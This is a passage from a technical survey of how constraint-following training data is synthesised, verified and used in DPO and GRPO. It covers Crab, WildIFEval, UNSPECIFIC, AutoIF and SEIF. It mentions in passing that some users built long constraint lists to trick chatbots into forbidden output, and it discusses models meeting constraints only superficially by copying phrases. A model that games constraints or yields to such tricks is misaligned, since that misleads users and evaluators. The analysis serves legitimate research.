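In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) derive constraints from existing responses. They take a request x with a good response y, identify constraints c that y already meets, and add c to x. The model then learns to produce the unchanged y from x and c together.

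Suppose the landlord's request already comes with this 25-word notice:

"The water will be off on Tuesday, so you may want to fill a jug or two beforehand. Sorry for the trouble."

From the notice, a program could derive the constraints "between 20 and 30 words", "no more than 15 words in a sentence", "include the word *water*" and "no question marks". A language model could add "use an apologetic tone" and "end with an apology". The notice meets all six, so it must be possible to follow the new instruction.

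Qi and colleagues used this method to build a dataset called Crab. The seed pairs came from four existing collections, including Evol-Instruct data, and each response had to be longer than 300 words so that there would be plenty of constraints to find. The paper gives the number of seed pairs as 13,500 in one place and 4,500 in another. The finished dataset has 13,500 instructions, so if the smaller number is correct, each pair was used about three times.

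The pipeline uses 19 types of constraint. Scripts generate six of them, including length, keywords and punctuation, because language models are unreliable at these. For a length constraint, the script counts the words in the response and picks a random range that includes the count. For keywords, it extracts the three most significant terms from the response. Llama 3 70B derives the other 13 types, such as style and paragraph structure, from the request and response, then checks that the response meets each constraint. The pipeline drops any constraint whose wording is too similar to the request or to another constraint. It usually combines six to eight constraints, 7.1 on average, in random order.

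Recognising constraints in existing responses is cheaper than writing new ones, and it is easier for the model than satisfying seven constraints at once, so an open model was enough. Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 examples by hand and found little noise.

A worked example in the paper shows that errors can still occur. The user requests an easy "J Perm", a sequence of turns for solving a Rubik's cube, and one constraint is that every word must have at least 15 characters. No word in the response is that long. A maximum of 15 characters would have been correct, so the script may have used the wrong template. The example comes from before the final sampling, so this constraint may not have reached the training data.

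The response in the same example also contains mistakes. It gives the length of its sequence as only 10 moves but lists 13, and one of them, "J", is not a move in standard cube notation. Another derived constraint, apparently based on that count, restates the request as a search for a sequence of "10-move or fewer". Back-translation can therefore turn an error in the response into a requirement that the same response fails to meet. It guarantees that an instruction can be satisfied only if the model and scripts describe the response correctly, and it doesn't improve a wrong answer.

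Because the constraints describe an actual answer, they are usually more relevant to the request than randomly drawn ones. But they reflect what the response happened to contain, which isn't necessarily what the user needed. In the cube example, the response must include the phrase "complicated finger tricks", which a beginner would hardly think to require. Such constraints can also give away parts of the answer.

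Qi and colleagues argue that back-translation also gives better responses, because they weren't written under constraints. To test this, they had Llama 3 70B respond to 100 instructions from IFEval and FollowBench, with and without the constraints. GPT-4o then scored the responses from 1 to 5 for how engaging, understandable, fluent and coherent they were. Responses written under constraints received full marks considerably less often. One lacked detail and contained the unfilled placeholder "[database name]".

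The scores don't measure whether a response meets its constraints, and a strict format could make even a good response less engaging. Still, the experiment suggests that the constraints in a pipeline like Conifer's make responses somewhat weaker. Crab avoids this problem, but for the same reason its examples seldom show a writer giving something up to meet a constraint. A model trained on them gets little practice in deciding what to sacrifice when a constraint and the request conflict.

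The range of constraints also depends on the range of responses. A pipeline can't derive "write in the style of Shakespeare" unless one of the responses is already in that style. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their seed responses vary little in style, and suggest combining back-translation with other methods for such constraints.

### Training a model to name the constraints

Qi and colleagues also used the data in the opposite direction. In ordinary supervised tuning, the model learns to predict the response from the request and constraints. In what they call reverse training, it sees the request and the response, and learns to predict the constraints. The two losses are

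L_f = −log P(y | x, c)

L_r = −log P(c | x, y)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text before the bar when it has seen the text after it. The combined loss is

L = α · L_f + (1 − α) · L_r

The researchers set α to 0 for 70% of the training on Crab and to 1 for the rest, so the model trained more on naming constraints than on meeting them. They used separate parts of the data for the two directions because the model might otherwise memorise the examples. They also mixed in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but only in the usual direction.

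The rationale for reverse training is that a model has to understand a constraint before it can state it correctly. Dropping reverse training lowered the average score on IFEval and FollowBench from 48.9 to 47.3, while dropping forward training on Crab lowered it only to 48.0. The differences are small, but they suggest that part of following a constraint is recognising what it requires, which a model can learn without practising how to meet it.

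### The three sources compared

A fixed list of constraints suits reinforcement learning, which needs verifiers but no stored responses. Back-translation suits supervised tuning, because every instruction comes with a response that should already comply. Constraints written by a model can be used for either, but the pipeline needs another way to check compliance.

| | Fixed list (IFTrain) | Written by a model (Conifer) | Read off a response (Crab) |
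|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to think a response can satisfy the instruction | Dictionary of conflicts between templates | GPT-4 found no conflict | An existing response should already satisfy it |
| Main cost | Writing templates and checking programs by hand | Many calls to a strong model for each seed | A supply of good responses, plus calls to an open model |
| Contradictions that can remain | Between three or more constraints, or between a constraint and the request | Any that the filter overlooks | Few, mostly where a script or model misreads the response |
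| Nonsensical instructions | Common, because nothing matches constraints to requests | Fewer, though the filter also removes some sensible ones | Inherited from the original request or response |
| Connection to the request | None, except by chance | Fits the topic, but the model invents the need | Fits one particular answer, whether or not the user needed it |
| Constraints it handles best | Hard | Soft, mainly on content | Both, but with little variety of style |

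## How closely do synthetic constraints resemble those people give?

A synthetic constraint resembles a real one if someone making that request would have a reason to impose it. A landlord might limit a notice to 40 words to send it as a text message, but would be unlikely to want every word in square brackets. Researchers have collected constraints from real conversations, so synthetic constraints can be compared with them.

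### Constraints in real conversations

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WILDIFEVAL*, built a benchmark from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between the public and chatbots. They selected the material in three steps:

1. They took the first message of each conversation and removed any that were not in English, involved code or contained toxic language.
2. Llama 3.1 405B judged whether each message set a task with constraints. They kept the 10% of messages for which the model gave "yes" the highest probability.
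3. GPT-4o split each message into its separate constraints. The researchers dropped the few tasks with more than eight.

This left 7,523 tasks and 24,731 different constraints, with an average of 3.25 per task. In one task, the user wants a poem about a puppy that is nervous about being adopted but comes to love its family. The poem must have 16 lines, mention the puppy's black spots and include at least two lines of dialogue from the family. In another, the model has to play a yoga coach and correct a student's three listed mistakes in an encouraging way, without mentioning any others.

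Lior and colleagues divided the constraints into eight types and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, classify them. The examples in this table come from their data and from the prompt that defined the types.

| Type | Example | Closest match in IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Required and forbidden keywords |
| Focus or emphasis | Focus primarily on the economic impact of the new policy | None |
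| Style and tone | Keep the tone informal | None |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | None |
| Quality | Make sure the answer is not biased | None |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words | None |
| Length | The poem should be 16 lines long | Number of words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Format and structure | Give each restaurant's name, then its description | Titles, sections and similar |

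The two most common types were "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis", both about content. IFEval covers content mainly through keywords, and a keyword check would accept a poem in which the spots belonged to a ladybird. Many of its other constraints concern the surface of the text. According to *M-IFEval* (2025), a multilingual version of the benchmark, 66 of the 541 English prompts ban commas and 33 set how often a particular letter must appear. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version for Indian languages, also lists repeating the prompt and putting the response in quotation marks as constraint types.

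Users also combined constraints selectively. For example, they seldom paired a format constraint with one on tone or persona. A program that draws templates at random combines them without regard to these patterns.

However, WildIFEval is not a neutral sample of what people want. Lior and colleagues removed coding tasks, and format constraints are clearly useful when another program has to read the output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *We Need Structured Output* that output constraints could save developers some of the repetitive work of developing, testing and integrating prompts. Some of the longest lists of constraints in WildIFEval came from users who were trying to trick a model into saying something forbidden. The classification is also rough, with "Keep the literature review concise and academic" counted as a length constraint. The exact shares of the eight types are therefore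 uncertain, but five of the types, including editing, have no counterpart in IFEval.

IFEval and WildIFEval rank models in much the same order, which is one defence of IFEval. Kendall's tau between them was 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. But tau was 0.96 between WildIFEval and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the agreement between IFEval and WildIFEval may only show that stronger models do better on most tests. It doesn't show that training on IFEval's constraints would improve performance on users' constraints.

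A better argument for training on at least some templates is that they can teach skills that users request and models often get wrong, such as counting words. The models had the most trouble with length, followed by format, and did well on focus and emphasis. Most of the constraints that nearly every model failed were about length, especially exact counts.

### A reason belongs to the request as well as the constraint

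People give odd constraints too. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extracted constraints from the same million conversations, held between April and August 2023, and kept 1,446 constraints. Those they extracted included "Don't use any pronouns" and "Include grammar mistakes". The people who gave these presumably had reasons, such as a word game or a character in a story, though either constraint could pass for a machine's invention.

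That reason can disappear when researchers move the constraint to a different request. Canaverde and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for using instructions that don't represent real use, but their own test attaches constraints drawn at random from the collection to questions that a language model wrote for invented personas. To make these random pairings workable, they kept only constraints that all their judges considered satisfiable for at least 70% of the sampled tasks. This favours constraints with little connection to any particular request. They also left out content constraints, the kind that users in WildIFEval gave most often, partly because these apply less broadly.

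A mechanical constraint can make sense with the right request. One sample request in WildIFEval's filtering prompt is for alliterative headlines for a holiday-rental website, each four to six words long and including a verb, with no words repeated between headlines. Banning repeated words is a sensible way to keep the headlines varied, but IFTrain's similar ban on repeating any word would serve no purpose in a mathematics problem.

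Pyatkin and colleagues did consult users. They collected some of their constraints by asking people outside the team what they had tried with models, and wrote the others themselves. One of the resulting IFBench templates requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The template doesn't fix the first letter, so this version of the landlord's notice would comply:

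"Tuesday: unavoidably vanishing water."

The landlord has no reason to want the notice in this form. It tells the tenants roughly what will happen, but the constraint leaves hardly any room for an apology or advice about filling jugs. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that the best one-sentence summary of a text would probably not follow this alphabetical pattern. They say some of their constraints look contrived because they focused only on checkable ones, and many constraints from real users are hard to check.

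More recent training data has the same limitation. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several constraints at once, uses a program to add one to six constraints, most often three to five, to each seed instruction. The program draws them from 26 types, all of which can be checked automatically. The number of constraints is close to WildIFEval's average of 3.25, but their content comes from a fixed list.

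### Copying the constraint into the answer

Back-translation, which derives constraints from a finished text, avoids pairing constraints with requests at random, but it can produce constraints so specific that they contain pieces of the answer. In an example from *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a constraint derived from a news article about student walkouts in Alaska requires the response to name the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser, even though the prompt for deriving constraints included an instruction to avoid proper nouns. A model can satisfy this constraint by copying the name into a sentence. Someone who wanted an article about the walkouts might not know who had organised them.

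Sharma and colleagues call this a copy-and-paste shortcut. It can lead to superficial satisfaction, in which a response meets a constraint in a passing detail without building it into the text. For example, a model might satisfy "the story should have a happy ending" by adding a final sentence saying that the ending is happy.

Their method has three parts:

1. **Shared constraints.** For each article, they find a similar one, excluding near duplicates. GPT-4.1 Mini then writes constraints that both articles meet. In the Alaska example, the constraint becomes a description of how people organised the protests, including the involvement of student government or community groups.
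2. **Selective hardening.** Constraints that fit two articles can be too easy, such as a requirement for a strong ending. GPT-4.1 Mini therefore writes an article from the request alone, without seeing the constraints. If this article happens to meet a constraint, the model replaces that constraint with a harder one and leaves the others unchanged.
3. **A second check on a summary.** GPT-4.1 Mini shortens each response to a quarter of its length, and a judge checks the constraints again. The idea is that a constraint built into the main story should survive the summary, while a copied detail should drop out.

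In the second part, articles written without the constraints already met 53% to 61% of the shared ones and 19% to 30% of those from a single article, depending on the type of text. A high satisfaction score can therefore include many constraints that the model would have met anyway.

### What happened to the scores

Sharma and colleagues used local US news for the main experiment. With each method, they produced 25 instructions with 39 constraints each, or 975 constraints in total. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3 8B wrote articles of about 500 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each constraint was met. The table shows the percentage of constraints satisfied.

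| Constraints | GPT-5 Mini: article | GPT-5 Mini: summary | Llama 3 8B: article | Llama 3 8B: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one article | 89.7 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 15.2 |
| From one article, easy ones hardened | 77.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 9.4 |
| Shared by two articles | 95.1 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 27.7 |
| Shared by two articles, easy ones hardened (full method) | 78.2 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 10.6 |

When the constraints came from one article, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 89.7% of them in the full text but only 48.4% in the summary. The full method reduced the article score to 78.2% and hardly changed the summary score, which was 46.5%. The gap narrowed from about 41 points to 32 only because the model met fewer constraints in the article.

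The effect of using two articles is clearer when both sets of constraints have been hardened. Using two articles then raised GPT-5 Mini's score on the summaries from 35.5% to 46.5%, while its score on the full articles stayed about the same. The model apparently built more of the shared constraints into the main story. For Llama 3 8B, the corresponding difference was about one point, well within the margin of error.

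Sharma and colleagues also measured how closely the wording of each constraint matched the most similar sentence in the response. For GPT-5 Mini, this similarity fell from 0.589 with single-article constraints to 0.561 with the full method, a drop only slightly larger than the largest standard error in the results. They consider the measure unreliable because writing style and other factors also affect it.

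### How much of the drop is superficial satisfaction?

Summaries also satisfy fewer constraints because they are short. With 39 constraints, a 500-word article has about 13 words for each, while a 125-word summary has about three. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving the models the hardened constraints and having them write 125-word articles directly. In this run, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 78.8% of the single-article constraints in full news articles, 37.1% in short ones and 29.3% in summaries, so writing to the shorter length accounted for about 42 of the 50 points lost. Llama 3 8B scored 31.2%, 21.2% and 6.5% respectively, so length accounted for a much smaller share of its drop.

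Even the remaining difference need not mean that constraints were met only superficially. The model that writes a short article is given the constraints and can choose details to fit them, but the summarising model is given only the article. Some good constraints also concern details. If a festival organiser wants the announcement to mention extra parking, one sentence is enough, even if a summary leaves it out. This may be why only 28% of the constraints met in news articles were still met in the summary, compared with 63% in blogs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that news contains more facts, which tend to appear in the details.

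The score also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote news articles under constraints from one article, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano both scored it as satisfying about 90% of them in the full text. For the summaries, Haiku's score was 24.2% and Nano's was 7.5%.

The articles may also have scored lower because the writing prompt prioritised natural flow and quality over satisfying every constraint, so a model could leave out an awkward constraint and still be following its instructions.

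### Did people find the constraints more natural?

To test how natural the machine-written constraints were, Sharma and colleagues had crowd workers write constraints for the same news-writing tasks. Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science then compared the two sets. For constraints from a single article, the annotators preferred the human version in 59% of comparisons and the machine version in 36%. With the full method, the figures were 41% and 48%.

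This suggests that shared constraints seem more natural, but the evidence is weak. The annotators gave the same answer in 60% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Each annotator judged only 25 pairs for each method, so the machine's seven-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The annotators chose the constraint they would prefer to see included in a response, and rated how likely they would be to include it themselves. These questions differ somewhat from whether a user would impose the constraint, because a sensible detail can do well on both even if nobody would think to demand it. The crowd workers who supplied the human constraints also weren't users with a need of their own. Because the annotators compared constraints in pairs, they didn't judge whether anyone would give 39 at once. Sharma and colleagues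 concede that few users are willing to type many constraints.

The experiments concern benchmark constraints and existing models. Sharma and colleagues argue that training a model to maximise how well it satisfies such constraints would encourage it to copy them, and that this might explain the superficial compliance they see in current models. This is a conjecture, because they didn't train a model on either kind of constraint or use the summary score as a reward. It is also plausible for supervised tuning, since a back-translated instruction may contain phrases from the response the model learns to reproduce. Testing it would require training two copies of a model, one on constraints from single articles and one on shared constraints, and comparing how they handle the same new requests.

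## How is compliance checked and turned into a training signal?

Pyatkin and colleagues could train only on constraints for which a person had written a checking program. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write these programs. Their method, AutoIF, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also used it to train the open Qwen2-Instruct models.

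### Having a model write the verifiers

AutoIF starts from a small set of handwritten constraints, each with a single condition, and goes through six steps:

1. **New constraints.** The model rewrites each constraint several times, and the pipeline removes duplicates.
2. **Code and tests.** For each constraint, the model writes several verification functions in Python and several test cases, which are sample responses with the expected verdict.
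3. **Cross-checking.** The pipeline runs every function on every test case. It keeps a function if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case if more than half of the functions agree with it. A constraint left without a function or a test case drops out.
4. **Back-translation.** The model reads each function and describes in words the constraint it checks. If a second model finds that this description contradicts the original constraint, the pipeline discards the constraint.
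5. **Requests and responses.** The pipeline attaches each remaining constraint to random requests from shared ChatGPT conversations, and the model writes several responses. A response stays if it passes more than half of the functions.
6. **Fit.** The model scores how well the constraint, request and response match, from 1 to 10. The pipeline removes anything below 8.

The verification functions don't test whether a response fits the request, so AutoIF has a separate filter for that. Dong and colleagues added it to catch constraints that conflict with the request, such as a two-word limit on a news article. Between 26% and 34% of the samples reached the required score, depending on which model ran the pipeline.

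The filter is limited, though, because a single score covers both the pairing and the response, and the model that gives the score also wrote the response. The filter also applies only to the initial data. When Dong and colleagues later sampled new responses from the model they were training, they ranked those responses using only the verification functions.

Leaving out the fit filter lowered the trained model's IFEval score by 1.4 points, and leaving out cross-checking lowered it by 1.6. Differences this small could be due to chance on a test of 541 prompts, although FollowBench scores fell by similar amounts.

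### A verifier for the tenant notice

For the landlord's two constraints, under 40 words and at least two uses of "sorry", a model might write this function:

```python
import re

def verify(response):
    words = len(response.split())
    sorries = len(re.findall(r"\bsorry\b", response.lower()))
    return words < 40, sorries >= 2
```

The function splits the response at spaces to count the words, then converts it to lower case and counts how often "sorry" appears as a whole word. It returns true or false for each constraint, and it returns true for both constraints whether the response is the careful 25-word notice or "Sorry, sorry."

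Suppose the model had left out `.lower()`. The careful notice contains one "sorry" in mid-sentence and one "Sorry" at the start of a sentence, so the function would count only one and fail the notice. A test case based on this notice would reveal the mistake, but if most of the functions made the same mistake, cross-checking would remove the correct test case and keep the faulty code. Back-translation might not catch the mistake either, because it would produce something like "use *sorry* in lower case at least twice", which is stricter than the original constraint but doesn't contradict it.

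### Constraints that code can't check

AutoIF covers only hard constraints. For *VERIF*, Peng and colleagues split the checking between code and a language model. They derived constraints from finished responses, as Qi and colleagues had done for Crab, and built a dataset of 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Qwen2.5-72B wrote Python checks for length, format and keyword constraints, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read through the code. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, checked all other constraints.

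Peng and colleagues chose this division after testing verifiers on pairs of responses, one of which followed the instruction better. The test set is called IFBench but is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each verifier identified the better response. In the "hard" pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints, and in the "soft" pairs it broke only soft ones.

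| Verifier | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so ties presumably count as errors. Even so, the best verifier often failed to tell the two responses apart, which makes the reward based on it noisy.

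That reward is

r = (h + s) / 2

where h is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and s is the same for the soft constraints. A response that misses one of its hard constraints but meets all the soft ones therefore earns 0.5.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3's supervised model from 68.4% to 84.5%. When Peng and colleagues used only the code, the IFEval score reached 74.7%, and the score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, fell from 63% to 59%. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so the code-only reward ignored most of what the instructions required. Using QwQ-32B for all constraints gave 81.7% on IFEval. It had judged hard constraints poorly in the earlier test, so a verifier that makes many mistakes can evidently still provide a useful signal.

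Judging with a reasoning model is also slow. Peng and colleagues trained on 32 instructions at a time, with 16 responses to each. Scoring these 512 responses with QwQ-32B on eight processors took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of each training step. They then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on 130,000 examples of QwQ-32B's verdicts. This judge took 120 seconds on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

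The form of the question matters too. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had a judge answer a checklist of specific questions about the soft constraints. Replacing the checklist with a single question lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 83.73% to 79.48%.

### Three uses of the same verdict

Of the four responses to the landlord in the opening example, only the 18-word notice, with its single apology, fails.

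For supervised tuning, developers use rejection sampling, in which they discard the failed notice and train the model to reproduce the three passing responses. Unless another filter removes "Sorry, sorry.", the model learns from it as much as from the careful notice.

For DPO, developers pair a passing response y⁺ with a failing one y⁻. If q is the full instruction, including its constraints, the loss for one pair is

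L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|q) / π_ref(y⁺|q)) − log(π(y⁻|q) / π_ref(y⁻|q)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under its frozen copy, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the passing response relative to the failing one. An instruction is useful only if developers have at least one response of each kind. In the landlord's case, one possible pair would teach the model to prefer "Sorry, sorry." to the 18-word notice.

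In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict becomes a reward. Training is online, meaning that the model writes new responses as it trains, so the verifier checks its current behaviour. Supervised tuning and DPO are usually offline, with developers collecting the responses beforehand, but DPO can also run online if they collect new pairs as the model changes.

### Comparing responses within a group

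Pyatkin and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same instruction. For instructions with several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues calculate the reward as

R = Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

where vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that set how much the constraint counts. If a result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the multipliers and weights are all 1, R is the number of constraints the response meets.

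GRPO then converts the rewards r₁ to r_G of a group of G responses into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes the four notices in the table. The sum gives rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The last two columns cover the case where a response must meet every constraint to earn a reward.

| Notice | Sum reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
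|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words, two apologies | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 18 words, one apology | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 60 words, two apologies | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 60 words, no apology | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. To limit each update, GRPO maximises the group's average of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β · KL

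where ρᵢ is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If ε is 0.2, a response with a positive advantage contributes nothing further once it has become 20% more likely. Guo and colleagues set β to 0, which removes the KL penalty, because a small one lowered their IFEval score from 83.73% to 82.62%. Pyatkin and colleagues also set it to 0 when they trained base models.

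*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that both types of reward have a weakness. An all-or-nothing reward is sparse, because a weak model may never meet every constraint. A sum or an average is ambiguous, because opposite mistakes can receive the same reward, as they do in the table for the 18-word notice and the 60-word notice with two apologies. The paper's solution is to take a failed response, delete the constraints it missed from the instruction, and train on the pair as a success. The 18-word notice would become a correct response to an instruction that only limits the length. As in back-translation, the constraints then describe a response that already exists.

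In *SEIF*, the reward is the share of constraints met. Replacing it with an all-or-nothing reward lowered the IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.6 points and its FollowBench score by 1.8. But Guo and colleagues made large gains with an all-or-nothing reward, perhaps because they chose instructions that their models could sometimes satisfy in full.

### Offline and online training

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts and verifiers. For DPO, they paired a response that met all the constraints with another that missed at least one. They ran each method from both Tülu 3's supervised model and the version that had also gone through DPO.

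| Starting model | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 76.89 | 85.77 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| DPO model | 79.67 | 89.65 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

When training started from the DPO model, GRPO beat another round of DPO by 10 points on IFEval, but by only 1.3 on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench. The DPO model had scored 81.1 on IFEval before this experiment, so the extra round of DPO seems to have made it slightly worse.

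The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the algorithm, because DPO learned from pairs of responses from five other models, while GRPO learned from the model's own new responses. Dong and colleagues provide a partial check, since they ran DPO both offline and online on Qwen2-7B. Switching from offline to online DPO raised the IFEval score from 44.7% to 46.6% with data from Qwen2-72B, and from 59.3% to 59.5% with data from GPT-4. New responses alone therefore probably don't explain a gap of 10 points.

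Offline methods did even worse in a comparison by Guo and colleagues, who started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column shows the share of instructions that could provide a training signal.

| Training | IFEval | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64% | – |
| Supervised tuning on passing responses | 72.09% | 40.33% |
| DPO | 71.53% | 20.22% |
| DPO in eight rounds, with new responses each time | 72.64% | 17.63% |
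| GRPO, with the full IFDecorator method | 83.73% | Not reported |

The offline methods had plenty of responses to choose from, because the model wrote 64 for each of the 3,625 instructions, or 232,000 in total. Guo and colleagues instead blame the low share of usable instructions. For about 60% of them, none of the 64 responses passed, so those instructions provided no examples for supervised tuning.

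This can't be the whole explanation. GRPO began with the same model and drew only five responses at a time, so at first it must have found even fewer passing ones. It could benefit from the harder instructions later, as the model improved, but the eight-round version of DPO could in principle have done the same, and it gained nothing. The researchers copied the settings for the alternatives from earlier work, and other settings might have done better. The full method's reward also included a judge's verdict on whether the response served the intent of the instruction, so the algorithm wasn't the only difference between the methods compared.

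Offline training on a model's own responses can work when the instructions are easier. In *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with one constraint per instruction and progressed to three. At each level, the model wrote four responses to each instruction, and the researchers used those that passed for supervised tuning, followed by DPO. To get more passing responses, they also showed the model one of its failed attempts. The share of new three-constraint instructions that LLaMA-3-8B satisfied rose from 15.81% to 38.36%. Its IFEval score, which depends mostly on other constraints, rose only from 68.22% to 68.50%.

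### Why earlier pipelines gained from supervised tuning

In earlier pipelines such as Conifer, a stronger model wrote the responses used to train the student. The student could therefore learn from examples of things it rarely or never did by itself, such as meeting four conditions in a short text. Rejection sampling draws on the student's own responses, so it can only reinforce what the student already does sometimes.

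AutoIF shows how much the teacher can matter. Supervised tuning raised Qwen2-7B from 43.6% to 44.5% on IFEval when the data came from Qwen2-72B, a much stronger model, and to 52.9% when it came from GPT-4. GPT-4 also produced more data, 25,000 examples against 10,000, but quantity is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the model still reached nearly 55% with 1/64 of GPT-4's preference data. Dong and colleagues point out that the teacher also writes the constraints, the code and the fit scores, so a better teacher improves more than the responses.

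The starting level probably matters as well. In tests by Peng and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter models trained on Crab and Conifer data and then with DPO scored 47.3% and 48.1% on IFEval. Guo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored far higher, at 72.64%. A model that starts low can improve a great deal just by imitating competent answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned from such answers, so its remaining room for improvement was on the instructions it usually failed.

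Reinforcement learning can work even if the model produces a good response only occasionally. Peng and colleagues found that the share of IFEval prompts on which Tülu 3's supervised model succeeded rose by more than 20 percentage points when it had 64 attempts instead of one. The model could already write those successful responses, and reinforcement learning could make them more frequent.

### Keeping instructions at a useful difficulty

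If every response in a group earns the same reward, none is better than the average and GRPO learns nothing from the group. With an all-or-nothing reward and a probability p that a response passes, the chance that a group of G responses contains both passes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response to an instruction passes independently with probability p, the chance that five responses include both a pass and a fail is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.1 and 5% when p is 0.01. Instructions that the model nearly always passes are just as unhelpful as those it nearly always fails.

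Guo and colleagues therefore select instructions by pass rate. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes eight responses to each instruction, and the pipeline keeps the instruction if one to four of them pass. It revises the rest, for example by adding constraints to those that were too easy. The researchers started with 21,000 instructions and, after five rounds, had 7,324 of suitable difficulty. They discarded 10,772 that had never produced a passing response.

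Discarding instructions that all eight responses fail removes impossible ones without anyone having to find the contradiction, but it also removes some that are merely hard. If each response has a 10% chance of passing, all eight will fail 43% of the time. Still, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.73% on IFEval with this selection and 79.11% without it. The researchers also found that the number of constraints doesn't reliably predict difficulty, since some instructions with few constraints were hard and some with many were easy.

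They then removed mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks, because the verifiers had no reference answers for them. This step would have removed a problem like the flower shop's. It left the 3,625 training instructions. Keeping these tasks lowered the IFEval score by 4.43 points and the average over 12 general benchmarks by 4.78.

*SEIF* instead trains its Instructor to write harder instructions. The Instructor alternates with the responding model, the Follower, so that one trains while the other stays fixed. Copies of the latest Follower serve as the judge and the filter. The Instructor again earns 1 minus the share of constraints met, but 0 if the filter rejects the instruction. Suppose the Instructor writes four instructions with five constraints each:

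| Instruction | Constraints met | Filter | Instructor's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | Keeps it | 0 | −0.98 |
| Hard but possible | 2 | Keeps it | 0.6 | +0.70 |
| Contradictory | – | Rejects it | 0 | −0.98 |
| Contradictory | 1 | Keeps it by mistake | 0.8 | +1.26 |

The hard instruction gets a higher reward than the easy one, as intended, but the contradictory instruction that the filter missed gets the highest. Such mistakes are common. In a test on 400 examples, the filter agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, and the judge about 74%. *SEIF* describes the reward as pushing instructions towards the limit of what the Follower can do, but the formula gives the highest reward to instructions on which the Follower meets no constraints. IFDecorator's pass-rate range excludes such instructions.

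The experiments in *SEIF* suggest that the filter still catches enough contradictory and invalid instructions for training the Instructor to help. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 73.9% to 78.6% on IFEval, compared with 75.9% when the Instructor wasn't trained. Without the filter it reached only 75.4%, so the bad instructions cancelled out the benefit of training the Instructor. Plain supervised tuning, a baseline in *SEIF*, reached 74.2%.

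## Does the training raise constraint-following skill, and does the skill transfer?

Training on constrained instructions clearly makes models better at satisfying the kinds of constraint seen in training. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar constraints, and some of this training lowers scores on tests that also require a good answer to the request.

### Supervised and preference tuning

The results for Conifer, Crab and AutoIF date from 2024, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Conifer gives the cleanest comparison because Sun and colleagues trained the same base models with and without the constraint data. They trained every version on 53,000 shared ChatGPT conversations and added Evol-Instruct or Conifer data for some. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model met every constraint. The IFEval figures use the benchmark's loose measure, which allows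 things like an extra opening line.

| Base model | Data added to the conversations | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Evol-Instruct | 44.0 | 40.7 |
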